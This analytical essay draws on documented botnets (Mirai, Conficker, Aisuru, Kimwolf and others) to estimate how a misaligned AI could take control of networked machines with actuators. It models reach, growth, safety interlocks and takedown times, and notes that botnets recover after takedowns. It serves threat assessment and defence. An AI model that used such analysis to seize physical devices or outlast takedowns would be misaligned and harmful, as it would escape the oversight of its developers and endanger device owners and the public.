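# What botnet history implies about a misaligned AI gaining control of physical machines

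## Botnets, actuators and the question being asked

A botnet is a set of devices infected with software that lets one operator control them all remotely. The word combines "robot" and "network", according to *Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The devices usually keep working for their owners, most of whom don't know that someone else can also control them. Twenty years ago nearly all of them were home computers, but many are now other connected devices. That term covers any equipment reachable over a network, including routers, cameras and industrial controllers.

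Nobody can manage a million machines one at a time, so a botnet needs a control channel, which consists of the servers, domain names or links between infected devices through which an operator sends commands. In the simplest arrangement, every infected device contacts a server for instructions. ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, calls such a server the botnet's "command and control". In a peer-to-peer botnet, the devices pass commands to each other, so defenders have no central server to seize. In both arrangements, a device that loses its control channel stays infected but has no one commanding it for the time being.

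### Who runs botnets, and why

Criminals run most botnets to make money. Many early botnets sent spam, because mail from thousands of home computers is harder to block than mail from one server. A large part of the trade today is renting out other people's internet connections. The customer of a "residential proxy" network sends traffic through a stranger's home, so that a bank or a website sees what looks like an ordinary household. In July 2026 Google and the FBI acted against one such network, NetNut. Analysts estimated in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) that it had at least 2 million devices. In one week of June they saw 316 separate clusters of attackers, including spies as well as criminals, apparently using its connections.

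The case against YunHe Wang suggests how much one operator can run. In the U.S. Justice Department's 2024 press release, *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, prosecutors allege that Wang and others infected millions of home Windows computers between 2014 and July 2022. Wang allegedly managed them through about 150 servers, half of them leased from US companies, and made about $99 million from 2018 onward by selling access. The US government estimates that customers filed 560,000 false unemployment insurance claims through the botnet's addresses, with confirmed losses above $5.9 billion. All of this comes from an indictment that no court had tested when the department published the release.

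Prosecutors describe the size of 911 S5 both as millions of computers and as more than 19 million internet addresses. The number of addresses can be far higher than the number of computers, because a home's address can change many times in eight years.

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, an operator directs traffic from many devices at one website or network until it can no longer serve its real users. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets used for such attacks, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had infected more than three million devices, mainly equipment such as video recorders, web cameras and WiFi routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Their operators sold access to other criminals, and some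 attackers demanded payment from the victims. The largest attacks reached a record of about 30 terabits per second.

Advertising fraud is another source of income, and here the operator may be the company that made the device. The security journalist Krebs (2026) reported in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that Google had traced a botnet of Android TV boxes to their manufacturer, Videostrong, which shipped them with malicious software. The software rented out the buyer's connection and ran the advertising fraud. Investigators also found it in karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth devices.

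States use botnets too. In 2024 the FBI disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras, recorders and storage devices that Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, had built and controlled. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, the botnet was meant to disguise intrusions as routine household traffic. The company also made money from it by giving paying customers an application for controlling infected devices.

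All these operators wanted devices for their connection or their ability to pass for a real household. According to the published accounts, none of them used a device to move, switch or heat anything.

### From a command to a physical effect

An actuator is a component, such as a motor, valve, switch or heater, that turns a command into a physical effect. NIST describes it as "the mechanism by which a control system acts upon an environment". A cyber-physical system, such as a power plant, vehicle or robot, uses software to control actuators. In NIST's definition, the behaviour of such a system depends on both its computing parts and its physical parts. The dependence on physical parts is easy to forget when the threat is software.

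Many connected devices have no actuator, or only a trivial one. A workshop paper from NIST distinguishes sensing (measuring something in the physical world) from actuating (changing something there). Every household or industrial connected device does at least one of the two. Thermometers and security cameras both sense. A camera that can swivel also has a motor, but not one that puts anybody in danger.

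Even when a device has a serious actuator, someone who controls the device does not necessarily control the physical process. One example is a garage door that its owner can close by telephone. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) requires that the opener be able to reverse a moving door within two seconds, in case someone is underneath. A backup timer reopens a door that has failed to close within 30 seconds, and a person can pull a handle to detach the door from the motor. DASMA (2020), a trade association of door manufacturers, explains that before a door is closed from out of sight, an alarm must sound and a light must flash for at least five seconds. It adds that not every third-party device or app is certified. A stranger who controlled the opener could open the garage, which might be a serious problem for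 the owner, but would have trouble hurting anyone with the door.

US rules, summarised in the FDA's *Microwave Ovens*, require every microwave oven to have two independent interlocks that stop the microwaves the moment the door opens, plus a monitor that shuts the oven down if either interlock fails. If these work, software that started a connected oven would heat only what was shut inside it. However, the FDA has received reports of ovens that seem to keep running with the door open.

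A small computer in a roadside cabinet, called the controller, controls which stream of traffic may go at a set of traffic lights. MARC (2023), the regional council for the Kansas City area, describes a separate piece of hardware used at all intersections, the conflict monitor, which overrides the controller and sets every light flashing if it detects an unsafe condition. Taking over the controller alone can therefore cause delay and some added risk, but it does not give conflicting streams a green light at the same time.

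Engineers designed all of these protections for faults and accidents. Whether they also stop an attacker depends mainly on whether the protection is a separate part, as in the traffic cabinet, or relies on the same electronics as the machine it guards. The protections are also narrow, as with the garage door rules, which cover people trapped under the door but not burglary.

### The concern, and the estimate it calls for

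A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, would start out as software on somebody else's computers, with no machinery of its own. If its aims required physical power, one way to get it would be to take over machines that people have already connected to a network. Some planners take this seriously enough to rehearse for it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

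A misaligned AI could also persuade or pay people to act for it, or its owners could give it robots to run. Botnet history is not relevant to either of these routes.

For the route through connected machines, the estimate breaks down into six quantities:

1. *N*, the number of devices the AI reaches.
2. *T*, the time it takes to reach them.
3. *a*, the share of those devices that have actuators.
4. *h*, the share of the devices with actuators where a command does harm, given whatever protections surround them.
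5. *C*, the time until defenders cut the control channel.
6. *R*, the time until the devices are clean, that is, free of the infection.

If *N*(*t*) is the number of devices reached by time *t*, then the number of machines through which the AI could do harm at that moment is, in the simplest case,

*H*(*t*) = *N*(*t*) × *a* × *h*, for as long as *t* is less than *C*.

*T* and *C* matter together because defenders might cut the AI's control before it has reached every device it could. In that case, the relevant number is how many devices it had reached by then. *R* matters because the old operator, or a new one, might take control of an infected device that has no operator.

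As an illustration, let *N* be three million, the combined size of the four botnets that authorities disrupted in March 2026. The percentages here are made up. Suppose that 5 percent of the devices have actuators (*a*) and that a command does harm at 2 percent of those (*h*). That leaves 3,000 machines. If *h* is 20 percent instead, the result is 30,000 machines for the same number of infected devices. Anyone judging an estimate that opens with an alarming number of infected devices should therefore look for *a* and *h*, which matter as much as *N* but are seldom mentioned in press releases about botnets.

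*a* should be measured among the devices that botnets actually reach, rather than taken from a survey of all connected devices. The botnets above consist largely of routers, recorders, cameras and TV boxes. Industrial controllers have far more relevant actuators, but controlling a million cameras does not give an operator control of any industrial controllers.

The formula is too simple in at least two ways. It treats each machine's harm as separate from the others'. A single water heater switching on hurts nobody, but a very large number switching on together might disturb a power grid, and in that case *h* depends on *N*. The formula also leaves out harm that needs no actuator, such as when a flood of traffic takes an important service offline.

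### Why botnets, and where the comparison is weakest

Botnets are useful evidence because they are the best-documented examples of one operator taking over very large numbers of other people's machines, with dates, sizes and court records. An exercise like RAND's cannot supply such evidence, because its designers choose how far the attack has spread before play begins.

Some botnets have also grown without anyone directing each step. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, spread as a worm, meaning malicious software that copies itself between machines without a person's help. This is about the closest precedent for software enlarging its own reach, but botnets in general don't spread this way. Videostrong's TV boxes left the factory infected, and prosecutors say Wang's software came with free privacy programs and pirated applications that people chose to install. A botnet that spreads through sales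 of TV boxes grows only as fast as shops can sell them, so its final size is useful evidence about *N* but almost none about *T*.

Botnet figures describe what operators achieved while others were trying to stop them, and any AI attempting the same thing would face much the same opponents. A value of *C* drawn from these figures is therefore more useful than one from a laboratory or a simulation. After the March 2026 takedown (a coordinated action that cuts an operator off from a botnet), the U.S. Justice Department thanked twenty companies and other private groups, besides its police partners abroad. Operators sometimes fight back. According to the Justice Department, while the FBI was disabling the Integrity Technology Group botnet, someone tried unsuccessfully to disrupt the operation by flooding the servers the FBI was using with traffic.

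The comparison is weakest on motive, because the operators in the record are human and most of them want money. Someone who rents out connections needs the devices to keep working and the owners to notice nothing, so tampering with a heater or a motor would only hurt the business. Botnet operators may have left actuators alone because they could not do much with them, or because they had no reason to try. The sizes and dates of botnets are not enough to determine which explanation is right. State hackers provide a partial check because they have aims beyond profit, but the Integrity Technology Group botnet also served mainly to hide traffic.

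Operators also get caught through their money. According to the U.S. Justice Department, investigators first turned to 911 S5 because its customers were using stolen credit cards at an online shop for the US armed forces. Wang's alleged proceeds went into a Ferrari, luxury watches and 21 properties, all traceable. An AI that had no customers and bought no luxuries would leave fewer such trails, which might make *C* longer. But the customers paid for the servers, and an operator without income has to get its computers some other way, which may leave other trails.

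The record includes only botnets that somebody found, a bias that would exist whatever the operators wanted. If some quiet botnets have never been noticed, the published times to discovery and takedown are too short, and nobody knows by how much.

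## Measuring how fast botnets grew

Nobody can count infected devices directly. Defenders see the traffic that devices send and the internet addresses it carries, so most published botnet sizes are counts of addresses or estimates based on them. These sizes can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The error affects both *N*, the number of devices reached, and *T*, the time it took, because measuring growth means comparing two sizes.

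### What a size figure counts

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reported Mirai traffic from 55.4 million IP addresses over seven months, but estimated that the botnet peaked at about 600,000 devices. Older botnets are also hard to count. Mariposa had 12 million members if one counts addresses, but 1 million if one counts machines. Estimates for the spam botnet Rustock ranged from 150,000 to 2.4 million.

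As with 911 S5, counting IP addresses overstates the number of infected devices, because a home's address changes and one infected camera can look like several. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), measured this effect for a worm that spread through Microsoft's web server software in the summer of 2001. Between 2 and 16 August they saw 2 million addresses spreading the worm, but only 143,000 in the busiest ten minutes.

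To find out which number was more accurate, the researchers divided the internet into small blocks of neighbouring addresses. For each block, they compared the total number of infected addresses over the two weeks with the largest number active within any two hours. In some blocks the two figures were equal, so the infected computers there had kept the same addresses. In many more, the total was far higher, up to fifteen times the two-hour figure. The researchers concluded that address counts do not accurately measure a worm's spread over periods longer than 24 hours.

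Short counts, by contrast, miss infected machines. A home router usually puts every device in the house behind a single address, so three infected devices can look like one. Moore and colleagues tried to detect such households by their heavier traffic, but machines and connections varied too much in speed for this to work except in the most blatant cases. Many infected machines were also office computers that people switched on at about eight in the morning and off before going home, so a ten-minute count misses those in places where it is night.

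The Mirai study dealt with this by counting active addresses at the start of each hour. Its main instrument was a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million addresses with no ordinary users, operated by the non-profit network Merit. Devices infected with Mirai contacted addresses all over the internet, including these, and their messages shared an accidental numerical pattern. Chance alone would have produced about 86 messages with that pattern in the study's data, which contained 116.2 billion. Each hourly count left out any address that had been silent for 20 minutes, so a device that changed its address overnight was not counted twice the next morning.

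Hourly counts are probably somewhat low, because they count devices that share a router as one and miss any device that has stopped searching in order to carry out an attack. These errors are small compared with the gap between 600,000 and 55.4 million, so a count over an hour or a day gives a much better estimate of *N* than a total over weeks or months.

The 600,000 figure can also mislead because no single operator controlled all those devices. Someone published Mirai's source code at the end of September 2016, and competing versions soon appeared. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers and domain names that shared no infrastructure. They could not prove that each group had a different operator, but they were confident that there were several operators. The peak came two months after the code was published, so it is a total for a family of botnets. An estimate of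 how many devices one operator has commanded should be lower.

### Mirai's first day and the early worms

Mirai appeared at 04:37 UTC on 1 August 2016, about 40 minutes after its operator finished two hours of preparation from a single rented server. Within a minute, 834 devices were spreading it. The number reached 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. By September it had settled between 200,000 and 300,000.

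The researchers could identify a type or maker for only 31.5 percent of their records of infected devices. Most of the devices they identified were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Any estimate of *a*, the share of devices with actuators, that uses Mirai therefore relies on this identified minority.

Antonakakis and colleagues report that the number of devices infected by Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes (a caption in the same paper gives 76). They considered this modest compared with two older worms, Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, and Blaster, which attacked Windows computers in 2003 and doubled every 9 minutes. Slammer, a worm that spread through Microsoft database software in January 2003, was much faster. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a report from the internet measurement centre CAIDA and its partners, Moore, Paxson and colleagues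 (2003) estimated that it doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during its first minute.

| Worm | Doubling time | Measured over | Machines reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | first minute | at least 75,000 |
| Blaster, August 2003 | 9 minutes | first few hours | over 100,000 |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 37 minutes | growth phase on 19 July | 359,000 |
| Mirai, August 2016 | 75 minutes | apparently the first 20 hours | 200,000–300,000 by September |

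Slammer doubled about 500 times as fast as Mirai but reached perhaps a third as many machines. It also doubled about 260 times as fast as Code Red, which reached nearly five times as many machines as Slammer and would have reached more if its author had not programmed it to stop spreading at midnight. The four cases in the table are too few to establish a general rule, but they don't support the idea that a fast start leads to a large botnet.

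Slammer and the July version of Code Red are also imperfect precedents because neither built a botnet. Slammer carried only code for spreading, so nobody could give orders to the 75,000 machines it infected. The two worms' growth curves are evidence of how fast software can spread, but not of how fast an operator can organise the infected machines.

### Growth towards a ceiling

A worm grows by having infected machines infect others, so at first more machines mean faster growth. This acceleration can't last long, because a botnet can only infect devices that share the weakness it exploits, unless it finds a new weakness. As the botnet approaches that limit, a growing share of its infection attempts goes to machines that are already infected or were never vulnerable.

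The standard description of this process is the logistic equation, which biologists also use for populations with limited food. In words, the number of new infections per hour equals the number of devices already infected, times the number that each could infect per hour if all the others were still uninfected, times the share of the ceiling that is still uninfected. In symbols,

d*N*/d*t* = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*),

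where *N* is the number of infected devices, *r* is the early growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. If the botnet starts with *N*₀ devices, the solution is

*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + ((*K* − *N*₀)/*N*₀) × e^(−*rt*)).

While *N* is small, the last factor in the first equation is close to 1, and the botnet doubles every ln 2/*r* hours, or about 0.69/*r*. Growth peaks at *rK*/4 new devices per hour, when the botnet reaches half its ceiling, and then slows. A botnet takes about 6.6 of these doubling times to grow from 1 percent of its ceiling to 50 percent, and another 6.6 to grow from 50 percent to 99 percent.

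Halving the doubling time halves *T* but doesn't change the final *N*. Doubling the ceiling doubles the final *N* and, if the rate stays the same, takes only one more doubling time. In practice the rate depends somewhat on the ceiling, because vulnerable machines are harder to find when there are fewer of them. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm able to infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes would need up to an hour to infect a population of 20,000.

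Moore and colleagues found that the logistic equation matched Code Red's growth on 19 July 2001 reasonably well, except at the upper end, where owners were already repairing or disconnecting machines and the worm stopped spreading at midnight. Slammer followed the equation closely at the start, but then slowed because its own traffic had clogged the networks it needed for spreading. The equation predicts that Slammer would go from one machine to 90 percent of 75,000 in a little under three minutes, but it took up to ten.

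Published doubling times can be too long to use directly in the logistic equation. The 8.5 seconds given for Slammer comes from an estimate that each infected machine could infect seven others per minute (60 / 7 ≈ 8.5), so it is the time one machine takes to infect one more. The number of infected machines doubles sooner than that, because newly infected machines start infecting others before the 8.5 seconds are up. With an *r* of 7 per minute, the logistic equation gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. The 37 minutes given for Code Red looks like the same kind of figure. If it were the true doubling time, with a ceiling of 359,000 machines, growth would have peaked at about 1,700 machines per minute, but the researchers recorded over 2,000. Using the wrong figure causes large errors over many doublings. In the two and a quarter minutes that 16 doublings of 8.5 seconds take, a population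 that doubles every 5.9 seconds doubles 23 times, which makes it 128 times larger.

Mirai is a better warning against extrapolation because anyone can check the arithmetic from its published counts. The doubling time is the time elapsed between two counts divided by the number of doublings between them.

- From minute 1 to minute 10, Mirai grew from 834 devices to 11,000. That is 3.7 doublings in nine minutes, or one every 2.4 minutes.
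- From minute 10 to hour 20, it grew from 11,000 to 64,500. That is 2.6 doublings in 1,190 minutes, or one every 7.8 hours.

The published doubling time of 75 minutes fits neither period. The passage that gives this figure doesn't specify a period, but it is probably an average over the 20 hours in which the botnet grew from one device to 64,500. That growth takes almost exactly 16 doublings, and 20 hours divided by 16 is 75 minutes. If this is where the number comes from, it averages ten minutes of very fast growth with a day of slow growth.

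Suppose an analyst had seen 11,000 infected devices on the morning of 1 August, somehow known the 75-minute doubling time, and projected that growth forward for 20 hours. Sixteen doublings would give about 720 million devices, or one for every six addresses in IPv4, the version of the internet protocol Mirai used. The forecast would have passed Mirai's actual plateau after about six hours and ended more than 2,000 times too high. With the 2.4-minute doubling time from the first ten minutes, it would have passed the plateau in less than 15 minutes.

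The ceiling only partly explains the slowdown. Mirai's growth had already slowed by 64,500 devices, well short of the 200,000 to 300,000 it later reached by exploiting the same weakness, so a single logistic curve doesn't fit. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the infected devices had little computing power and poor connections, that most attempts to infect new devices failed, or that the operator's servers could not keep up. The initial growth may also have been slower than it appears. A single device could hardly have infected 833 others in a minute, so the first count probably includes many devices that the operator had lined up during the two hours of preparation.

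The first number to ask for when judging an estimate is the ceiling, *K*, along with an explanation of how it was derived. An early growth rate projected without a ceiling can produce any total if the projection runs long enough.

The growth rate matters when defenders are trying to act before the botnet reaches full size. If they cut the control channel during the growth phase, each doubling time of delay doubles the number of devices the operator had. Many network managers began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that human responses do nothing to limit the spread of a worm that fast and that defences would have to be automatic.

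### How the ceiling moves

A ceiling applies only to a particular weakness at a particular time. It falls when owners install a manufacturer's repair (a "patch"), and the Code Red worm gives a rough idea of how much. Its first outbreak reached 359,000 addresses in a day. When it became active again on 1 August 2001, after nearly two weeks of news coverage, it reached about 275,000 by midnight. Moore and colleagues attributed the difference to patching, which would mean that owners had lowered the ceiling by about a quarter.

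Owners were strikingly slow to patch their machines, given that the patches existed before the worms did. Microsoft released the patch for Code Red on 26 June, more than two weeks before the worm's first version appeared. For Slammer, the gap was about six months. In both cases, the worm could infect only machines whose owners could have protected them and had not.

An operator can increase the number of devices it is able to infect by finding another weakness. On 26 November 2016, a version of Mirai began to exploit a newly discovered weakness in home routers. By the end of the month, the total number of infected devices across all competing operators reached its peak of 600,000, two to three times the September plateau.

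The new devices were in different regions from the earlier ones, which had been concentrated in South America and Southeast Asia. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5 percent of infections in September. Between 25 and 27 November, seven of the ten most affected networks dropped in the ranking as European providers such as Eircom and TalkTalk entered it. By 10 December those providers had fallen back, which Antonakakis and colleagues attribute to prompt patching.

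Botnet growth over months therefore tends to come in steps. Each step follows the discovery of a new weakness and can be steep, but between steps the number of devices stays level or declines. An analyst who fits a smooth curve through several steps is in effect forecasting how often someone will find a new weakness and how common the affected products will be. The early growth of the most recent botnet provides very little information about either.

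The staircase is also relevant to *a*. Devices that share a weakness usually share a manufacturer or a component, and the Mirai study found that the market shares and design decisions of a few electronics companies largely determined which devices the botnet contained. The ceiling for devices with actuators is therefore the number that share a weakness, are connected to the internet and remain unpatched.

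### Aisuru, 2024 to 2025

Aisuru, one of the four botnets that authorities acted against in March 2026, followed the same pattern. The Chinese security company XLab first described it in August 2024. According to XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025), the botnet's operators gained access to a new supply of routers in April 2025, and it passed 100,000 devices soon afterwards. Before the end of that month, someone posted a screenshot of what looked like the operators' control panel, showing more than 300,000 active devices. The manufacturer later cut off this supply of routers. In September, XLab still put the botnet's size at around 300,000.

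So Aisuru apparently grew sharply in April and then stayed about the same size for about five months. The evidence for how much it grew is thin. The screenshot came from the operators' enemies, who wanted the police to take an interest and so had good reason to exaggerate the botnet's size. Much of the other evidence came from an anonymous informant. XLab checked the informant's account against its own records of the group's servers and attacks and found it highly credible, but those records could not confirm the number of devices.

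In October 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, also gave an estimate of 300,000. The article cited XLab's report, so the number probably came from there. Botnet size estimates are often repeated this way, so two publications that agree may share a single source.

Two months later, Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025), a report from a company that shields websites from floods of traffic, put Aisuru at about 500,000 devices and said it had doubled in four weeks. That implies about 250,000 devices four weeks earlier, which fits the earlier estimates. If the measurement is right, Aisuru's doubling time in the autumn of 2025 was more than 500 times as long as the published figure for Mirai's first day.

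There are two reasons to be careful with Cloudflare's data on Aisuru's growth. First, Cloudflare sees the addresses that take part in attacks, and these change quickly, with 74 percent active for two days or less. It also counted rented cloud servers along with routers and cameras. Second, Cloudflare may have been looking at two botnets. Its list of Aisuru's control domains includes the one through which XLab began to track a separate botnet, Kimwolf, on 24 October. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) has since acknowledged that it and other experts probably attributed some of Kimwolf's early activity to Aisuru by mistake. Some of Aisuru's apparent growth in the autumn could therefore be Kimwolf's.

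Part of Aisuru's growth also came from taking over a competitor's devices. When US authorities dismantled Rapper Bot in August 2025, Aisuru's operators quickly took over devices left without an operator, according to Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout whom KrebsOnSecurity interviewed. The two groups had been fighting over the same video recorders for some time. When botnets rely on the same weaknesses, the number of vulnerable devices limits their combined size, and one botnet can double in size without any increase in the number of infected devices worldwide.

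### Kimwolf, 2025 to 2026

Kimwolf consists mainly of Android TV boxes and is several times larger. It had been active since at least August 2025, but the first good measurements date from December. XLab took control of one of its domains and pointed it at a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that infected devices contact instead of the operator's server. CyberInsider reported that 2.7 million IP addresses contacted the sinkhole between 3 and 5 December, with a peak of 1.83 million on the 4th. XLab concluded that the botnet had more than 1.8 million devices.

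In effect, XLab took the busiest single day as its estimate, in keeping with the 24-hour limit from the Code Red study. It pointed to the changing addresses, which make the count too high, and to people in different time zones switching off their TV boxes at different hours, which makes it too low. XLab also saw only the devices that used that one domain, which lowers the count further, so "more than 1.8 million" is about as precise as anyone could be.

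Synthient, a small security company founded by Rochester Institute of Technology student Benjamin Brundage, estimated more than 2 million devices by early January 2026, which is close to XLab's figure. But XLab found the most devices in Brazil, India, the United States and Argentina, while Synthient ranked Vietnam first and included Saudi Arabia and Russia in its list. The companies seem to have observed different parts of the botnet, or the same botnet at different times, so their similar totals are weaker evidence of its size than they appear.

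SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reported that Synthient had seen roughly 12 million addresses in a week and that the botnet might be much larger than earlier estimates. Judging by Code Red, a week is too long for an address count to support that, because devices change addresses. Two million devices would produce 12 million addresses if each used six during the week. That is a lot of changes, but Code Red's address count over two weeks was 14 times the count in its busiest ten minutes.

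Kimwolf grew much faster than Aisuru. In early December, Brundage told KrebsOnSecurity that it had almost doubled in the past week, so its doubling time was then slightly over seven days. All of its new devices were on connections that one company, IPIDEA, rented out through its residential proxy network. IPIDEA advertised more than 100 million connections in a single week. Although this is a marketing figure and counts connections instead of vulnerable devices, it suggests that Kimwolf was still some way below the largest size it could reach.

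Brundage also watched Kimwolf recover from an attempt to shut down its control servers. It went from "almost nothing" to 2 million devices in a couple of days. If "almost nothing" means 10,000 devices, the botnet doubled about every six hours. It had originally taken at least three months to reach about the same size. By the time of the recovery, the operators already knew where the vulnerable devices were and how to reach them, so they mostly had to repeat what they had done before. This is perhaps the most important recent observation for estimating *T*. The months a botnet took to grow the first time include searching and failed attempts, so they are a poor guide to how long it would take somebody who already has a working method.

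Such a method can suddenly stop working. Brundage warned IPIDEA on 17 December, and within about a week the company replied that it had blocked the route the operators were using. He thought the fix had worked. That would have reduced the number of new devices Kimwolf could infect, but it didn't affect the devices Kimwolf already controlled.

There is no separate public count for Kimwolf in the following months. When the authorities acted in March 2026, the US Justice Department gave only a combined figure for all four botnets.

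## Cutting operators off from their botnets

Defenders can usually break a botnet's control channel without touching the infected devices. Registries, the organisations that run domain endings such as .com, can block domain names. Hosting companies and network carriers can disconnect servers, and courts can order them to. Police can arrest the operator, and a large company can stop doing business with a manufacturer whose products arrive infected.

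An analyst can take values for *C*, the time until defenders cut the control channel, from past uses of these methods. In most of the cases below, the operator or someone using the same software later came back, so *C* usually marks the start of an interruption, and the analyst also needs to estimate how long it lasts.

### Blocking domain names

Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers on 21 November 2008, infected millions of them. Each day an infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for new instructions. The lists differed between versions of the worm. The worm's author needed to register only a few of the names, but researchers could generate the lists too and register the names first.

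The security company Support Intelligence was soon registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense and pointing them at sinkholes. On 28 January 2009 it asked ICANN for help with the cost. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that the registry operator Neustar thought the arrangement "fundamentally unsustainable" because so much depended on one person.

On 3 February, about ten weeks after the worm appeared, ICANN, the FBI, Microsoft and several registries met in Atlanta. The registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block the names without a court order. ICANN mainly coordinated and considered waiving contract terms that might have hindered the registries. This coalition became the Conficker Working Group.

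The author responded within weeks. On 20 February Microsoft received reports of a new version, which from 1 April would choose from 50,000 domain names a day, spread over more than 100 domain endings. Most of the new endings belonged to individual countries, and some national registries refused to block names without a court order. The group had less than three weeks to organise the blocking. Even if it had blocked 99.9 percent of the names, the author could still have used the remaining 50 a day. Piscitello writes that blocking registrations "does not scale".

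The US Department of Homeland Security later commissioned a history of the effort, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), based on interviews with 15 members. Nearly all of them thought the group's biggest success was keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet. They thought its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers, and millions were still infected when the history came out.

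The group's success was only partial. Nearly a million computers moved to the new version despite the blocking, and that version could also pass files directly from one infected computer to another. In April 2009 the author used those links, which the group had only partly closed, to deliver a further version, which installed a spam program called Waledac on some machines. Nobody knows what the author would have done with full control, so any estimate of the harm the group prevented is a guess. But the group clearly made the botnet much harder to command for as long as its members kept blocking domain names every day.

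### Disconnecting servers

Blocking domain names leaves the operator's servers running, but network carriers can disconnect the company that hosts them. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, rented servers to the operators of several of the largest spam botnets, including Srizbi and Rustock. Brian Krebs, then at the *Washington Post*, spent about four months collecting evidence on McColo and sent it to the carriers that connected the company to the internet. On 11 November 2008, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric cut McColo off, Hurricane Electric within about an hour of looking into the evidence. Neither carrier needed a court order, because each could stop serving a customer.

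Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once. When Srizbi's infected computers could no longer reach their servers, they began trying domain names from a changing list, much as Conficker's did. The security company FireEye registered those names before the operators could, which Piscitello says worked "with some success". FireEye stopped after about two weeks because of the cost, and the operators promptly registered the next names and regained control. But Srizbi never recovered its old share of the world's spam.

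Rustock's operators recovered their botnet even sooner. On 15 November another carrier reconnected McColo for a few hours before also cutting it off, and in that time the operators moved their botnet to servers in Russia. Total spam had returned to its earlier level by about March 2009, four months after McColo was first disconnected. Rustock remained a major source of spam until March 2011, when Microsoft obtained a court order and US marshals seized the botnet's servers.

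Carriers still use this power, usually against individual servers. By January 2026 the carrier Lumen had spent four months blocking traffic to more than 550 control servers used by Aisuru and Kimwolf. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) described this as significantly impairing the operators' control. Two months later, prosecutors counted more than three million devices in those two botnets and two others. A carrier can act quickly and without a warrant, but it can block traffic only on its own network, and operators can replace servers cheaply.

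Operators can also rent from "bulletproof" hosts, which are slow to respond to complaints and many of which operate in countries where foreign police have little influence. Several of the oldest have declined recently. According to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), new firms have replaced them and the market has become more fragmented. That could make it difficult to repeat the disconnection of McColo, which had such a large effect because so many operators had rented from one company.

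Spamhaus (2026), an organisation that tracks spam and malicious software, identified 14,952 botnet control servers in the first half of 2026, 30 percent fewer than in the previous six months. But the number of servers is a poor guide to the number of devices under control. After the March 2026 seizures, Aisuru's operators ran what remained of the botnet for months from about one server at a time.

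### Getting a court order

Microsoft's action against Waledac, the spam botnet that Conficker had helped to spread, gave defenders a way to compel registries that would not act voluntarily. Microsoft sued 27 unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. On 22 February 2010, about 14 months after researchers first noticed the botnet, the judge ordered the registry for .com to switch off 277 domain names. The court kept the case sealed until the names had stopped working, because a warning would have given the operators time to move.

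The order was not enough by itself, because Waledac was partly peer-to-peer. Researchers working with Microsoft had to disrupt the links between infected computers at the same time. Together, these steps cut off the operators, and Waledac did not recover in its old form. World spam levels barely changed, since Waledac had sent only a small share of the total. About ten months later, researchers found Kelihos, a botnet so similar that they at first took it for a new version of Waledac.

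A court order binds only those within the court's jurisdiction. Microsoft could rely on one because the .com registry is an American company, no matter where the people who registered the names live. A registry in Russia or China would not have had to obey the same order, though it might have been persuaded to. Court-authorised operations can also miss part of a network. In early 2024, the US government took down the KV botnet, which Chinese state hackers used. A related group of devices called JDY kept running, and *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (Paganini, 2026) reported that it contained more than 1,500 devices in June 2026.

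### The operation of 19 March 2026

The operation against Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad used most of these methods. The botnets had attacked the US Defense Department's own internet addresses, and the department's criminal investigative service used warrants to seize American-registered domain names, virtual servers and other equipment. Police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators the same day. About twenty companies helped, including PayPal, carriers and cloud providers. The US Justice Department said the operation was aimed at preventing new infections and "limiting or eliminating" the botnets' ability to attack.

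When the authorities acted, XLab had known about Aisuru for 19 months, and Kimwolf had been active for only about seven. *Botnets never die* (2025), an XLab article published by APNIC, reports that Aisuru's operators went quiet in September 2024 after the company exposed them, then returned in October with a new version.

The best evidence of what happened next to Aisuru comes from *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* by the security company Bitsight, which had been recording the commands sent to Aisuru's devices since February. For three weeks before the seizure, Bitsight saw an average of 1,559 attack commands a day. The number fell from 686 to zero overnight. On 15 April Bitsight found the botnet again, using a new domain name. After that it saw an average of 521 commands a day, about two-thirds fewer than before the seizure, with several outages lasting for days. By July it was seeing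 no new attack commands.

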